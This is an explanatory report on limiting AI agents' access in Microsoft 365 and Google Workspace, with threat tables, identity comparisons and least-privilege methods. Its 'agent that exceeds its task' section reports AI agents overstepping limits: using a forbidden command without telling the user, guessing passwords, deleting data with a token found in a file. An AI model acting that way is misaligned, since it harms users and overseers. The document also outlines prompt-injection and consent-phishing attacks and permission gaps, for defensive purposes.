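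An attacker who compromises a supplier can also reach the tenant through the supplier's software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers may publish tools under names similar to legitimate ones, and that a tool can return instructions to the model along with its results. If the firm installed a compromised MCP server, the attacker could both steal tokens and inject prompts. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly.

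### An application that gets permission by deceit

An attacker can also request their own token through an application, which may pose as an AI assistant or another useful program. The attack succeeds when an employee or administrator approves the application's request for access.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes how UNC6040 has stolen data from companies' Salesforce accounts since October 2024. Members of the group phone a company's call centre and pretend to be IT support staff fixing a connection problem. They guide an employee to the Salesforce page for connecting applications and get them to approve a malicious one, often a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for moving data in bulk. Salesforce then issues the application a valid token, which the group uses to export customer data.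 Some victims have received extortion demands, sometimes months after the theft.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, doesn't help here because a genuine user has approved the application. Resetting that user's password doesn't remove the application's access. The activity can also look as if it comes from a trusted integration, because Salesforce itself issued the token.

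None of the FBI's examples involves an AI agent, but the method suits attacks on companies where staff often connect new agents. An employee who has recently approved several may not look closely at the next one.

In a tenant that uses Microsoft's managed consent policy, the caller would have to deceive an administrator, which should be harder. But an administrator's approval could expose the whole tenant, so the administrator should check the publisher and requested permissions with someone other than the caller.

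### An agent that exceeds its task

The agent can also misuse its write access without any attacker, as in the PocketOS deletion. Some failures are errors, such as a wrong figure in a report. Others happen because the agent does more than anyone asked, often to get around an obstacle or fix a problem it has noticed.

Anthropic found that, in training, Claude Opus 5 often did more than the user had requested, especially on coding tasks, where it added fixes, tests and new files. In one session, a user asked only for an explanation of some code. The model noticed a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, then fixed it without asking and told the user what it had changed. In every training session that Anthropic's reviewers read in full, the model disclosed its additions, though sometimes only in part.

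Anthropic also saw rarer and more serious cases in its internal use. In one, the model's instructions prohibited fetching web pages with command-line tools. When the permitted tool couldn't open a page, the model rationalised breaking the rule, used a forbidden command and didn't tell the user. An earlier version guessed common passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Attempts to get around safety checks or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses Anthropic monitored. If each of the firm's 50 agents produced 1,000 responses a month, that rate could mean up to five attempts across the firm each month.

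The risk remains in newer models. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Anthropic claimed in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its new model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse, but said the model still had limitations.

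The reporting agent might misuse its access in less dramatic ways. If the hours in the tracker didn't add up, it might "correct" another team's rows. If an invitation to a client contact failed, it might send the report to someone with a similar name in an old email. The agent could classify both actions as helpful, and an agent with Files.ReadWrite.All would have permission to do both.

Clear instructions make these mistakes less likely, but according to Crane, they didn't stop the PocketOS agent. Narrower permissions are more dependable. If the platform lets the agent write only to the tracker and the folder for new reports, its attempts to "fix" any other file will fail. The firm would still need a separate check on the cells the agent changes in the tracker.

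### Threats to the reporting agent

For this firm, mistakes by the agent are probably the most frequent threat, because they need no attacker and could happen every month. A stolen token could do the most damage if the agent has application access.

| Who | Way in | What happens | Effect on the firm | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants instructions | A document that an employee saves on the project site | The agent shares the documents folder with the outsider | The outsider can open up to 5,000 files | A policy check that lets the agent share each report only with that client's contact |
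| An employee with few rights | An ordinary request to the agent | The agent copies figures from a folder that the employee can't open | Confidential client data reaches the wrong staff | A check of the employee's own rights before the agent acts |
| A token thief | A supplier's systems, or a file that contains the credential | The thief sends calls directly to Microsoft Graph | With application access, the thief could change all 200,000 files in about 11 hours | A rule that accepts the credential only from the agent's known network addresses |
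| A malicious application | A phone call or a misleading consent prompt | An employee or administrator approves it, and it gets its own token | The application can change whatever the approval covers, up to the whole tenant | Consent by an administrator who has checked the publisher and the permissions |
| The agent itself | A normal task with an error or obstacle in it | The agent edits other teams' files or guesses a recipient's address | Clients may get wrong invoices or each other's reports | Permission to write only to the tracker and the folder for new reports |

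## Choosing the agent's identity and working out what it can reach

None of the controls in that table helps with an agent the firm doesn't know it has. An administrator therefore starts with an inventory of the firm's agents, recording whose credentials each one uses and what those credentials can reach.

### Where agents show up

The tenant's directory records every consent. In Entra, according to Microsoft, consent to delegated access creates an `oAuth2PermissionGrant` object, and consent to application access creates an `appRoleAssignment`. An administrator can list both through Graph and pick out the applications that can write. The results include both agents and ordinary software, so someone has to go through them to identify the agents.

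Agents may also appear in the tenant's unified registry, which is now Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Foundry, a Microsoft service for building agents, creates and manages their identities automatically, so no one has to register them by hand. In September 2026, Microsoft began moving older agents from Copilot Studio, another of its tools for building them, to the new kind of identity, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an AI-written log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

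The firm is most likely to miss agents that employees build inside other business software. A sales manager can build one in a customer database, and it often runs on an OAuth grant or API key she already has, so no new identity appears in the directory. The agent runs on the software supplier's servers, so security software on her laptop doesn't detect it. The directory may show only that she once allowed an automation service to use her files, and several agents may rely on that grant. To count them, an administrator has to open the service's admin console and ask the people who built them.

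Keys and tokens that employees have saved in files won't appear in any of these places. The PocketOS agent found its token in such a file, so the inventory should include a search for stored credentials on every site an agent can read.

### What three security companies found

Nudge Security sells software that finds the AI tools a company's employees use. Its 2026 report, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it*, uses data from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median was seven agents, and about 44 per cent had more than 10. More than half had agents on at least two platforms. Help Net Security doesn't say how many customers the data covers, and companies that buy this software may use more AI than others. The software also counts only the agents it detects.

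Syskit, which sells software for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and the UK. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 91 per cent were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. But only 43 per cent had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools, and 4 per cent could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour. Nine per cent (about 29 respondents) let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it. All worked at organisations with 500 or more employees, so the results are weak evidence about a firm of 300.

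Delinea, which sells identity security software, surveyed IT and security leaders and other employees. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42 per cent of the leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36 per cent of IT respondents could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. The article gives no sample size.

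The last two surveys disagree sharply about policy. In Delinea's, 99.7 per cent of leaders said they had a formal policy on the data that AI tools and agents could access, while 22 per cent in Syskit's had one on what agents may access. Delinea's question covered AI tools of every kind, which may explain part of the gap, but a difference that large suggests the answers depend heavily on the wording. All three companies sell products for the problems they report. Nudge's data is the best evidence that employees' credentials are in wide use, because it comes from observed systems. Administrators can't use any of these percentages to work out how many agents a particular tenant has.

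### Comparing the three kinds of identity

Once the firm knows an agent exists, it has to decide whose authority the agent should use. The choice affects more than reach:

| | Delegated access | Application access | Agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the scopes and the user's rights both allow | Everything the grant covers | What people have shared with the account, within its scopes |
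| Name on a change | Usually the employee's | The agent's | The agent account's |
| The employee changes job | Reach changes with her rights, and old rights may remain | No change | No change |
| The employee leaves | The agent stops when the firm disables her account | The agent keeps running | The agent keeps running |
| Stopping the agent | Revoke its grant and end its sessions | Disable its identity | Disable its account |

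Delegated access suits an agent that acts for the user making the request, because the platform checks that user's own rights. Microsoft advises against granting application permissions where delegated ones would be enough, and Compass Security also prefers delegated permissions where possible.

Its main weakness is that the agent's actions are hard to tell apart from the user's. If the project manager and her agent both edit the tracker, its version history will usually show her name for both, so either could be blamed for the other's mistake. If she moves to another department and nobody removes her old access, the agent can reach the files from both jobs. If she leaves the firm, the monthly reports stop when it disables her account, unless the agent uses an API key that still works.

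Application access suits a scheduled job that nobody needs to watch, provided the firm can limit that access to the files the job needs. The agent's changes appear under its own name, and stopping it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. But the platform doesn't check the rights of the person who made the request, so the firm has to control who can start the agent. The agent may also keep running for years after the only person who understood it has left.

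An agent account suits an agent that needs a mailbox, a presence in Teams (Microsoft's chat and meetings product), or access to a system that accepts only users. For other work, Microsoft recommends not using one, because it adds licences, group memberships and user policies to manage. Staff can easily understand how to share a folder with an agent account, but they can also easily forget to unshare it. An administrator can disable the account immediately, but reducing its access requires finding and removing each share and group membership.

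The identity also determines which sign-in rules apply. Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for allowing or blocking sign-ins, checks the identity that Entra issues the token for. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* states that a rule for agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because Conditional Access then checks the user. It also states that a rule for "all users" doesn't apply to agent accounts, which need a rule that selects agents. A firm that blocks sign-ins from abroad for all users may therefore not be blocking them for its agent accounts.

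### Calculating effective reach

In the calculation, the set theory symbol ∩ means everything in both sets, and ∪ means everything in at least one of them.

```
Delegated access:    what the scopes cover ∩ what the user can reach
Application access:  what the grant covers
Agent account:       what the scopes cover ∩ what people have shared with it so far

Total reach:         reach in system 1 ∪ reach in system 2 ∪ ...
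```

An administrator should work out what an agent can reach separately for reading, changing and sharing, because an agent can often read far more than it can change. If the agent has several grants in one system, the administrator also has to combine the files they cover, counting each file once.

The reporting agent has Files.ReadWrite.All, and in this example each of the 40 sites holds 5,000 files. The project manager belongs to six sites and can edit files on four of them. With delegated access, the agent can read 30,000 files and change 20,000 of them. With application access, it can read and change all 200,000, whatever her own rights are.

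The number of files an agent account can reach may grow over time. For example, a firm might give the account editing rights to a project site in January. Two other sites are open to all staff for reading, and the account can probably read those too, because Compass Security found that such accounts appear to behave like regular users. If so, it can read 15,000 files and change 5,000. In June another team wants a report, gives the account editing rights to its own site and forgets to remove them. The account can now read 20,000 files and change 10,000, although no administrator has approved anything since January.

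| Identity | Can read | Can change | Time to change them all at 5 writes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated by the project manager | 30,000 | 20,000 | 67 minutes |
| Application access | 200,000 | 200,000 | 11 hours |
| Agent account in January | 15,000 | 5,000 | 17 minutes |
| Agent account in June | 20,000 | 10,000 | 33 minutes |

A shorter time here means less to damage, since all four agents write at the same speed.

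What an agent can reach can depend heavily on which sites are open to everyone. In a Syskit survey reported by Infosecurity Magazine, 41 per cent of organisations left SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions, and 33 per cent had files shared with "Everyone". An agent account in one of those tenants may start with access to thousands of files that nobody chose to share with it.

Now suppose the firm connects the agent to its customer database to look up the 12 client contacts. The developers use a connection that the sales team already shares, which can edit all 8,000 customer records. If the agent has delegated access, it can now change 20,000 files and 8,000 records, although it only needed to read 12 of those records. The connection also creates a new way to leak data, because the agent can copy a confidential note from the database into a report that it sends to a client.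 An administrator who reviews the two systems separately would see an agent that reads records in one and writes reports in the other, and might approve both.

Any working password or token in a file the agent can read adds to its total reach as well, as it did at PocketOS.

### When an administrator signs in

Suppose an IT administrator tries the reporting agent with delegated access and accepts the same permissions as the project manager did. Over the years he has made himself an owner of all 40 sites so he can fix problems on them. The agent can now change 200,000 files, as many as with application access, although the permission list still shows one delegated scope.

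Microsoft 365 administrators don't automatically have access to every file, so the figure would be lower for an administrator who had never added himself to the sites. But he could add himself at any time, and the agent would then have access to those sites too.

The user's own rights matter even more with scopes that cover the directory. An ordinary application with the delegated form of User.ReadWrite.All can do little beyond editing the project manager's own profile when it acts for her, but it can change the accounts of all 300 employees when it acts for a Global Administrator. Microsoft blocks this permission for agents in its new identity system, but the block doesn't apply to an agent that the firm has registered as an ordinary application.

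An administrator's consent for the whole organisation lets the agent use the same scopes for every employee who signs in, but doesn't give it the administrator's own rights. The firm should therefore work out what the agent can reach when the most privileged person who might use it runs it, and have administrators use an ordinary account for everyday work with agents.

### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

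Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a set of directory objects made for agents. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of project notes. It separates four things that an ordinary application registration partly combines:

| Object | What it is | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | A template for one kind of agent | The credentials, and a list of permissions that its agents may inherit |
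| Blueprint principal | The record of that blueprint in a particular tenant | The consents that administrators have given |
| Agent identity | The identity the agent acts under | Direct and inherited permissions, but no credentials |
| Agent user | An optional agent account | Whatever people share with it, but no password |

The agent identity has no credential of its own, so it gets a token in three steps, which Compass Security describes:

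1. The blueprint proves its identity to Entra with a credential, such as a certificate, and receives an exchange token for one agent identity.
2. The agent identity presents the exchange token in place of a credential.
3. Entra issues an access token with the agent identity's permissions.

This arrangement leaves fewer secrets to protect, but each one gives access to more agents. If the firm created all 50 agents from one blueprint, a thief with the blueprint's certificate could act as any of them. Separate blueprints for reporting, invoicing and other kinds of work would limit the damage. The firm can also block all of a blueprint's agents instantly by disabling the blueprint, according to Microsoft.

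Inherited permissions save administrators from approving the same request many times. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows it and an administrator has consented to it on the blueprint principal. The blueprint can list permissions one by one or allow all permissions for a service, such as Graph. Microsoft warns that under the second setting, agents automatically inherit any permission an administrator later grants to the blueprint. An administrator who approves a new permission intending it for one agent could therefore also give it to 20 others.

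These permissions are easy to miss. They didn't appear when Compass Security listed the permissions on an agent identity, so a reviewer also had to check the blueprint and its principal. According to Semperis, another identity security company, a test version of Microsoft Graph now has two properties that show them. Microsoft's `a365 query-entra blueprint-scopes` command also lists a blueprint's scopes and whether anyone has consented to them.

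Some blueprints belong to outside suppliers, who keep the credential in their own tenant while the agent identities exist in the customer's. Anyone who obtains that credential can act as those agents, much as the thieves did with Drift's tokens, and the customer can't replace it. Compass Security also found that a blueprint principal could always create more agent identities, even when the displayed consents didn't include that permission. The customer should therefore repeat its inventory, because an approved supplier can add agents without asking again.

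### Who is responsible for an agent

Every agent identity needs a sponsor, the person or group accountable for its purpose. It may also have an owner, who handles the technical side. Sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. This is sensible because a project manager who notices an error in an agent's report can stop the agent immediately and leave the repair to someone else. If a sponsor leaves the firm, a Microsoft workflow can transfer the responsibility to their manager.

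The owner of a blueprint can add a credential to it and then act as every agent made from it. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who could change these objects, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners could carry out every action it tried on a blueprint, including adding a credential, and so could people with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. The firm that runs the tenant should therefore protect an owner's account as carefully as it protects the agents' permissions.

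Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed, and recommends a quarterly search for agents that have no sponsor. A policy in preview can notify the owners of unused agents after 60 days, disable the agents after 90 and delete them after 455. The reporting agent runs every month, so the policy would not affect it. An agent that prepares the annual accounts would be disabled for most of the year unless the firm excluded it from the policy.

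### What Microsoft blocks, and what it still allows

Microsoft stops administrators from giving agents some of the most powerful roles and permissions in Entra. An agent can't be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft sums up the limits on permissions as "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents".

The same page lists more than 80 roles that agents can hold. They include SharePoint Administrator, which manages every site in the tenant, and Exchange Administrator, the equivalent for mail. Teams Administrator and AI Administrator are also on the list. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, holders of the AI Administrator role can grant consent for the whole tenant and manage agents' credentials, so an agent with that role might be able to approve permissions for other agents. Microsoft has also dropped its rule against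 agents holding custom roles, which a tenant defines for itself, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91 per cent. Many permissions are harmless, but the 944 included six Graph application permissions that Compass considers dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. One of them, Application.ReadUpdate.All, allows an agent to add credentials to other applications, although Microsoft blocks the similar Application.ReadWrite.All. Another allows an agent to assign directory roles. In Azure, Microsoft's platform for servers and databases, Compass saw no limits on the roles an agent could hold, and even Owner was available.

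Compass did this work in about two weeks and warns that the system is changing quickly, so Microsoft may have closed some of these gaps. Compass didn't test Conditional Access, which might stop an agent from using a permission it holds. But Microsoft's documentation lists the assignable roles, and these are enough to show that Microsoft's statement about tenant-wide control is too broad. The statement describes the Graph permissions on Microsoft's blocked list better than the full range of access an agent can get.

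That Microsoft list has 59 permissions, including Files.ReadWrite.All and its equivalent for sites, Sites.ReadWrite.All. It omits Mail.ReadWrite, which as an application permission covers every mailbox in a tenant. It includes Calendars.Read but not Calendars.ReadWrite, so an administrator can't assume that Microsoft has blocked a permission just because it has blocked a weaker one.

The list covers delegated and application access separately, which matters for the reporting agent. Microsoft's statement about tenant-wide writing points to the application form of Files.ReadWrite.All, and Microsoft's project notes on files describe the delegated form as available to an agent account. The block on this permission therefore probably applies only to application access. The firm can confirm this by trying the grant in a test tenant, because Graph rejects a blocked permission with error 400. It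 should repeat the test from time to time, since Microsoft says the lists will change.

If the block does work this way, the firm can't use a Graph permission to give the reporting agent access to all 200,000 files while the agent uses an agent identity. The firm could still give it that access by registering it as an ordinary application, which Microsoft advises against, or by making it a SharePoint Administrator, which would let it add itself to any site.

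### An identity for the reporting agent

The monthly job needs the 5,000 files on one site. Delegated access would let the agent change four times as many files, and the reports would stop when the project manager left. An agent account would start with access to the right site but could gain access to others whenever someone shared them with it. The best choice is probably application access through the agent's own identity, with a grant that covers only the project site. The firm should let only the project manager start the agent.

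The inventory entry might look like this:

```
Agent:              Monthly client reports
Sponsor:            Project manager
Owner:              IT administrator
Identity:           Own agent identity, application access
Blueprint:          Client reporting, shared with no other agent
Connected systems:  Microsoft 365
Can read:           5,000 files
Can change:         5,000 files
Next review:        April 2027
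```

Until the firm has set up the narrower grant, delegated access under the project manager's sign-in is safer than application access to everything.

### The same choices in Google Workspace

Google Workspace has close equivalents, but its version of application access works differently:

| Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | A user's OAuth consent | What the scopes and the user's rights both allow |
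| Application access | A service account with domain-wide delegation | What the scopes cover, for every user in the organisation |
| Agent account | A service account or ordinary user account with which people share files | What people have shared with it so far |

A service account is an account for software. It has an email address but isn't one of the firm's users, and at first it can't open any of their files. A super administrator can give it access through domain-wide delegation, by entering the service account's identifier and a list of scopes in the Admin console. The software can then name any user in the organisation when it asks for a token, and act as that user within those scopes.

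If the firm used Google Workspace, its developers might write the reporting agent so that it always acted as the project manager. In normal use, the agent would then reach only her 30,000 files. But the service account's credential would also let the software act as any other employee, and Google's setting has no field for limiting delegation to certain people. The administrator should therefore count as reachable every file that any of the 300 employees can open, which is probably close to all 200,000. If the scopes include managing user accounts, the software could also act as a super administrator and change those accounts.

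Attribution is also worse than with Microsoft's application access. The service account acts as the named user, so a file's history shows that user's name even if she didn't know the agent existed.

The firm could avoid domain-wide delegation for the reporting agent by putting the project's files in a shared drive, Google's storage space for a team, and adding the service account as a member. The agent would then reach 5,000 files under its own name. Google may treat the service account's address as external, so an administrator might have to allow it in the sharing settings first. If the firm has already set up delegation for an agent that doesn't need it, a super administrator can remove the entry from the Admin console without affecting files that people have shared with the service account directly.

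## Narrowing what an agent may create and change

The reporting agent edits one existing file a month and creates 12 new ones, so write access to the whole project site is far more than the job needs. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An administrator can come close to that by basing the agent's permissions on its task.

### From a task to a list of permissions

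The first step is to write the task as a list of operations on named resources. The project manager should help, because developers may simply list whatever permissions made their tools work in testing. For the monthly reports, the list has five lines:

```
READ     the project documents         project site
READ     the 12 contacts' addresses    project site
CREATE   12 reports                    Reports folder
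EDIT     hours and status              tracker spreadsheet
SHARE    each report                   one contact at that client
```

The second step is to remove everything that isn't on the list. The agent doesn't need to delete files, edit other people's documents or change the site's settings. It doesn't need the customer database either, because the project manager can keep the 12 contacts' addresses in a file that the agent can read but not change.

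The third step is to limit what remains. Microsoft recommends limits by resource, data and operation, with an expiry time for any higher privilege:

| Limit | For the reporting agent |
|---|---|
| Place | Read one site, and write only to the Reports folder and the tracker |
| Data | Keep personnel and salary files on a different site |
| Operation | Create reports and edit the tracker, but delete nothing |
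| Time | Hold write access only during the monthly run |

Each limit reduces the agent's effective reach:

| Access | Files it can read | Files it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Application access to every site | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Write access to the project site | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Read access to the site, write access to one folder and the tracker | 5,000 | The tracker and the reports in the folder |
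| The same, with write access only during the run | 5,000 | The same files, for about two hours a month |

If the Reports folder holds a year's work, the agent can change 144 reports and the tracker. Moving the old reports to another folder each month reduces that from 145 files to 13.

### Granting access to one site or folder in Microsoft 365

Microsoft Graph has scopes that give an application no access until somebody names the resource it may use. Their names end in "Selected":

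| Scope | What someone can then grant |
|---|---|
| Sites.Selected | A whole site |
| Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected | A list or document library |
| ListItems.SelectedOperations.Selected | Individual list items, files or folders |
| Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Individual files or library folders |

According to Microsoft, an application has access only if an administrator has consented to the scope in Entra, someone has granted the application a role on a particular resource, and the application has a token that contains the scope.

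The reporting agent needs Sites.Selected to read the site and Files.SelectedOperations.Selected to write. The administrator then makes the grants:

```
POST https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/sites/{project site}/permissions
{"roles": ["read"],
 "grantedTo": {"application": {"id": "{agent}"}}}

POST https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/drives/{library}/items/{Reports folder}/permissions
{"roles": ["write"],
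 "grantedTo": {"application": {"id": "{agent}"}}}
```

The third and last request is the same, but with the tracker's identifier in place of the folder's. When the agent tries to write to a file, SharePoint checks for a grant on that file or on something above it, such as its folder or site. It finds the "write" role in the Reports folder, but if the file is elsewhere on the site it finds only "read" and refuses the call. The firm should try this in a test tenant first to confirm that Microsoft accepts these grants for an agent identity.

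The agent should have neither of the other two roles, "owner" and "fullcontrol". An application with Sites.Selected and either role on a site can grant access to the lists and files there, so the agent could widen its own permissions.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) gives a worked example in which an application has write access to one folder. The application can't see the site's other libraries or other folders in the same library. It also can't search for the site, so its developers may have to put the site's identifier in the code.

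These grants have several limits:

- The "write" role covers reading and modifying, with no separate roles for creating, editing and deleting. The firm should assume that the agent can delete reports in its folder.
- Each grant consists of an application, a resource and a role, with no condition for a sensitivity label. To keep a confidential file from the agent, the firm has to move it or block it in some other way.
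- A grant on a folder or file breaks inheritance, which means the item no longer follows the site's permissions automatically. SharePoint also limits how many items can have their own permissions, so thousands of grants on single files would be a poor design.
- Search may stop working. In a comment on a developer blog post from Microsoft (2024), a reader reported that Graph's search needed a broader scope than Sites.Selected and, once he added one, searched everywhere.
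- Some products don't support the narrower scopes. In Fivetran's *SharePoint* support thread, a customer found that per-file access worked through Graph but failed in Fivetran's data connector, and the company confirmed that the connector didn't support it.

Developers may be tempted to fix the last two problems quickly by adding Sites.Read.All or Files.ReadWrite.All. The narrow grants remain but no longer limit anything, because the platform honours every scope in the token.

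### Other narrow permissions

Graph has two other constraints that may be useful for agents. Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder limits an application to its own folder in OneDrive, which would suit an agent that only saves its own work. The firm probably can't use the delegated form, though, because an older Microsoft reference describes it as valid only for personal accounts. The "OwnedBy" constraint applies to directory objects. An agent with Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy can manage the applications it created or owns, while Application.ReadWrite.All covers every application in the tenant.

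Teams has resource-specific consent, which works much like a Selected scope. In an example from *Lost in Permissions* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 applications, the owner of two teams gives an application access to one without affecting the other.

Google Drive's nearest equivalent is the `drive.file` scope, which Google defines as permission to see, edit, create and delete only the files that someone uses with the application. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to ask for broad Drive access if their users only need to upload, download or delete specific files.

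A person would have to select thousands of files before the reporting agent could read the whole project through `drive.file`. The firm could instead combine `drive.file` with `drive.readonly`, which lets the agent read every file the user can read. If the project manager granted both scopes, the agent could read her 30,000 files but change only the tracker and the reports it had created. Its write access would be slightly narrower than in Microsoft 365, because it couldn't change a file that a colleague had put in the Reports folder. But `drive.file` allows deletion too, so neither platform's narrow scope lets an agent create files without also letting it delete them.

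### Tool lists and temporary access

The firm can restrict operations further by choosing which tools the model receives. The reporting agent needs only a few of the 35 tools in Microsoft's SharePoint server, plus the firm's own tool for the tracker. If the firm leaves out every deletion tool, the model can't delete a report through its tools, even though the token would allow it.

A tool list doesn't limit the values the model supplies when it calls a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but the paper argues that common defaults treat having a tool as having authority for a particular call. A tool list also doesn't stop someone who has stolen the token, or an agent that can run its own commands,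 as the PocketOS agent did. The token's scopes therefore have to be narrow as well.

Microsoft also recommends just-in-time elevation. The agent keeps the same identity and a minimal everyday role, gets extra access for a particular job, and loses it automatically afterwards. For the reporting agent, a scheduled script could create the two write grants before the monthly run and delete them two hours later. Someone with a stolen credential could then write for only 2 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, although they could wait for the next run.

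The script can grant access, so the agent must not be able to edit it or read its credential. The script could crash before it deletes the grants, and Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. A separate daily check should find and delete any write grant more than two hours old.

### One agent or two

The agent reads documents that may contain planted instructions, and it can also write to the tenant. The firm could split the job between a reader, which has read access to the 5,000 files, and a writer, which can change only the Reports folder and the tracker. A planted instruction would then reach an agent that can't write anything to the tenant. Someone who stole the writer's credential couldn't read the project documents.

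The two agents still have to exchange information, and any free text the reader passes to the writer can contain a planted instruction. The writer should accept only fixed fields, such as a client number from 1 to 12 and a number of hours, and ordinary code should reject anything else. This works for figures but not for a paragraph describing the month's work, which has to be free text.

The reader also shouldn't be able to tell the writer to make arbitrary changes, since that would give the reader indirect write access. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a rule for chains of agents in which each delegation must be narrower than the one before. Under this rule, a reader with no write access would have none to pass on. The project manager would instead delegate the writing job directly to the writer, with limits such as the folder and an expiry time.

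Splitting an agent in two adds an identity to review and a handover that can fail. If the firm split all 50 of its agents, it would have 100. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing when a workflow includes both investigation and repairs. This makes sense because an agent that makes repairs can do more damage than one that only investigates. One agent may be enough if it reads only documents that trusted staff have written.

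For the monthly reports, the firm could probably replace the writer with a script that puts checked figures into a template. The script wouldn't need a language model, so planted text couldn't change which files it writes. The reader would still need a model to understand the project documents, and a person could check any paragraph it drafts.

### How permissions grow

An agent's permissions can grow even after a careful start. Microsoft says this commonly begins when a team gives an agent a broad administrator role to get a pilot working and never reduces it.

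Suppose the firm ran its pilot as an ordinary application with Files.ReadWrite.All, then added the reporting agent's narrow grants under the same registration. The agent can still change all 200,000 files, because the new grants don't replace the old permission. The administrator has to revoke the old consent and then confirm that the agent can no longer write to another site.

An agent's task can also expand after it is deployed. For example, another of the firm's agents might check all 40 sites for broken links with read-only access. If it works well, someone might ask it to fix the links too and give it write access to every site. This seemingly minor request would let an agent that couldn't change any files change 200,000 of them. Adding an operation to an agent's task list should therefore require a new approval. In this case, the administrator could create a separate repair role that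 covers one site at a time and expires.

Permissions that are reasonable individually are sometimes unreasonable in combination. Suppose a contracts agent can read confidential contracts and save summaries in a staff folder, and a newsletter agent can read that folder and email people outside the firm. Neither agent can both read contracts and email outsiders, but together they can send contract details outside the firm.

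With 50 agents, there are 2,450 possible sender-receiver pairs, too many for a reviewer to check from memory. A script can map where each agent writes and which agents read from each place, then look for a path from confidential data to an outside recipient. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar check at the design stage, across all of an organisation's agents.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes choosing credentials for each task, which would prevent some of this growth. Each role has a maximum set of permissions, software narrows it to fit the current task, and a policy forbids dangerous combinations. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. But the software that classifies tasks can make mistakes, and a fixed list is simpler to check for a job as regular as the monthly reports.

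### When there is no smallest permission

The procedure assumes that an administrator can tell which of two permissions is smaller. One permission is smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does and more. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. There was no single smallest choice for about 30 to 33 per cent of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2 per cent of tasks based on Google's resources.

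One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are enough:

| Scope | API methods it allows | Google services it reaches | Can it write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

Neither scope contains the other. A firm that fears damage should choose the read-only scope, and one that fears leaks might choose the other.

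Microsoft gives most Graph permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the level isn't always enough to decide which permission to grant. For example, two permissions that let an application list and create consent grants are both at level 4, although one covers 11 API endpoints and the other covers 355.

Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents run into this problem. The method also counts operations but not how many files each one can affect, which matters more for the reporting agent.

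### Calculating the smallest set with MiniScope

An agent that uses several services may need dozens of API methods, and working out the scopes by hand is slow. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the work. Their system stands between the agent and its services:

1. It reads each service's documentation to find out which scopes allow which API methods, and arranges the scopes from broad to narrow.
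2. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
3. A solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. A scope's cost is the number of methods it allows.
4. If the plan needs new permissions, the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse them.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions and only then attaches the user's real credential.

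The third step solves this problem:

```
minimise     the total of cost(s) over the chosen scopes s
subject to   at least one chosen scope allows each planned call
```

Suppose a plan has two calls. One broad scope covers both calls but allows 40 methods in total. Two narrow scopes each cover one of the calls and allow 5 methods. The narrow scopes add up to 10 methods, compared with 40 for the broad one, so the solver selects the narrow pair.

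Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for 10 real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added only 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes directly, commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83 per cent of cases and open-source ones in 20 to 34 per cent. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models both left out permissions that a job needed and granted ones it didn't use. Calculating the scopes is therefore more reliable than asking a model to suggest them.

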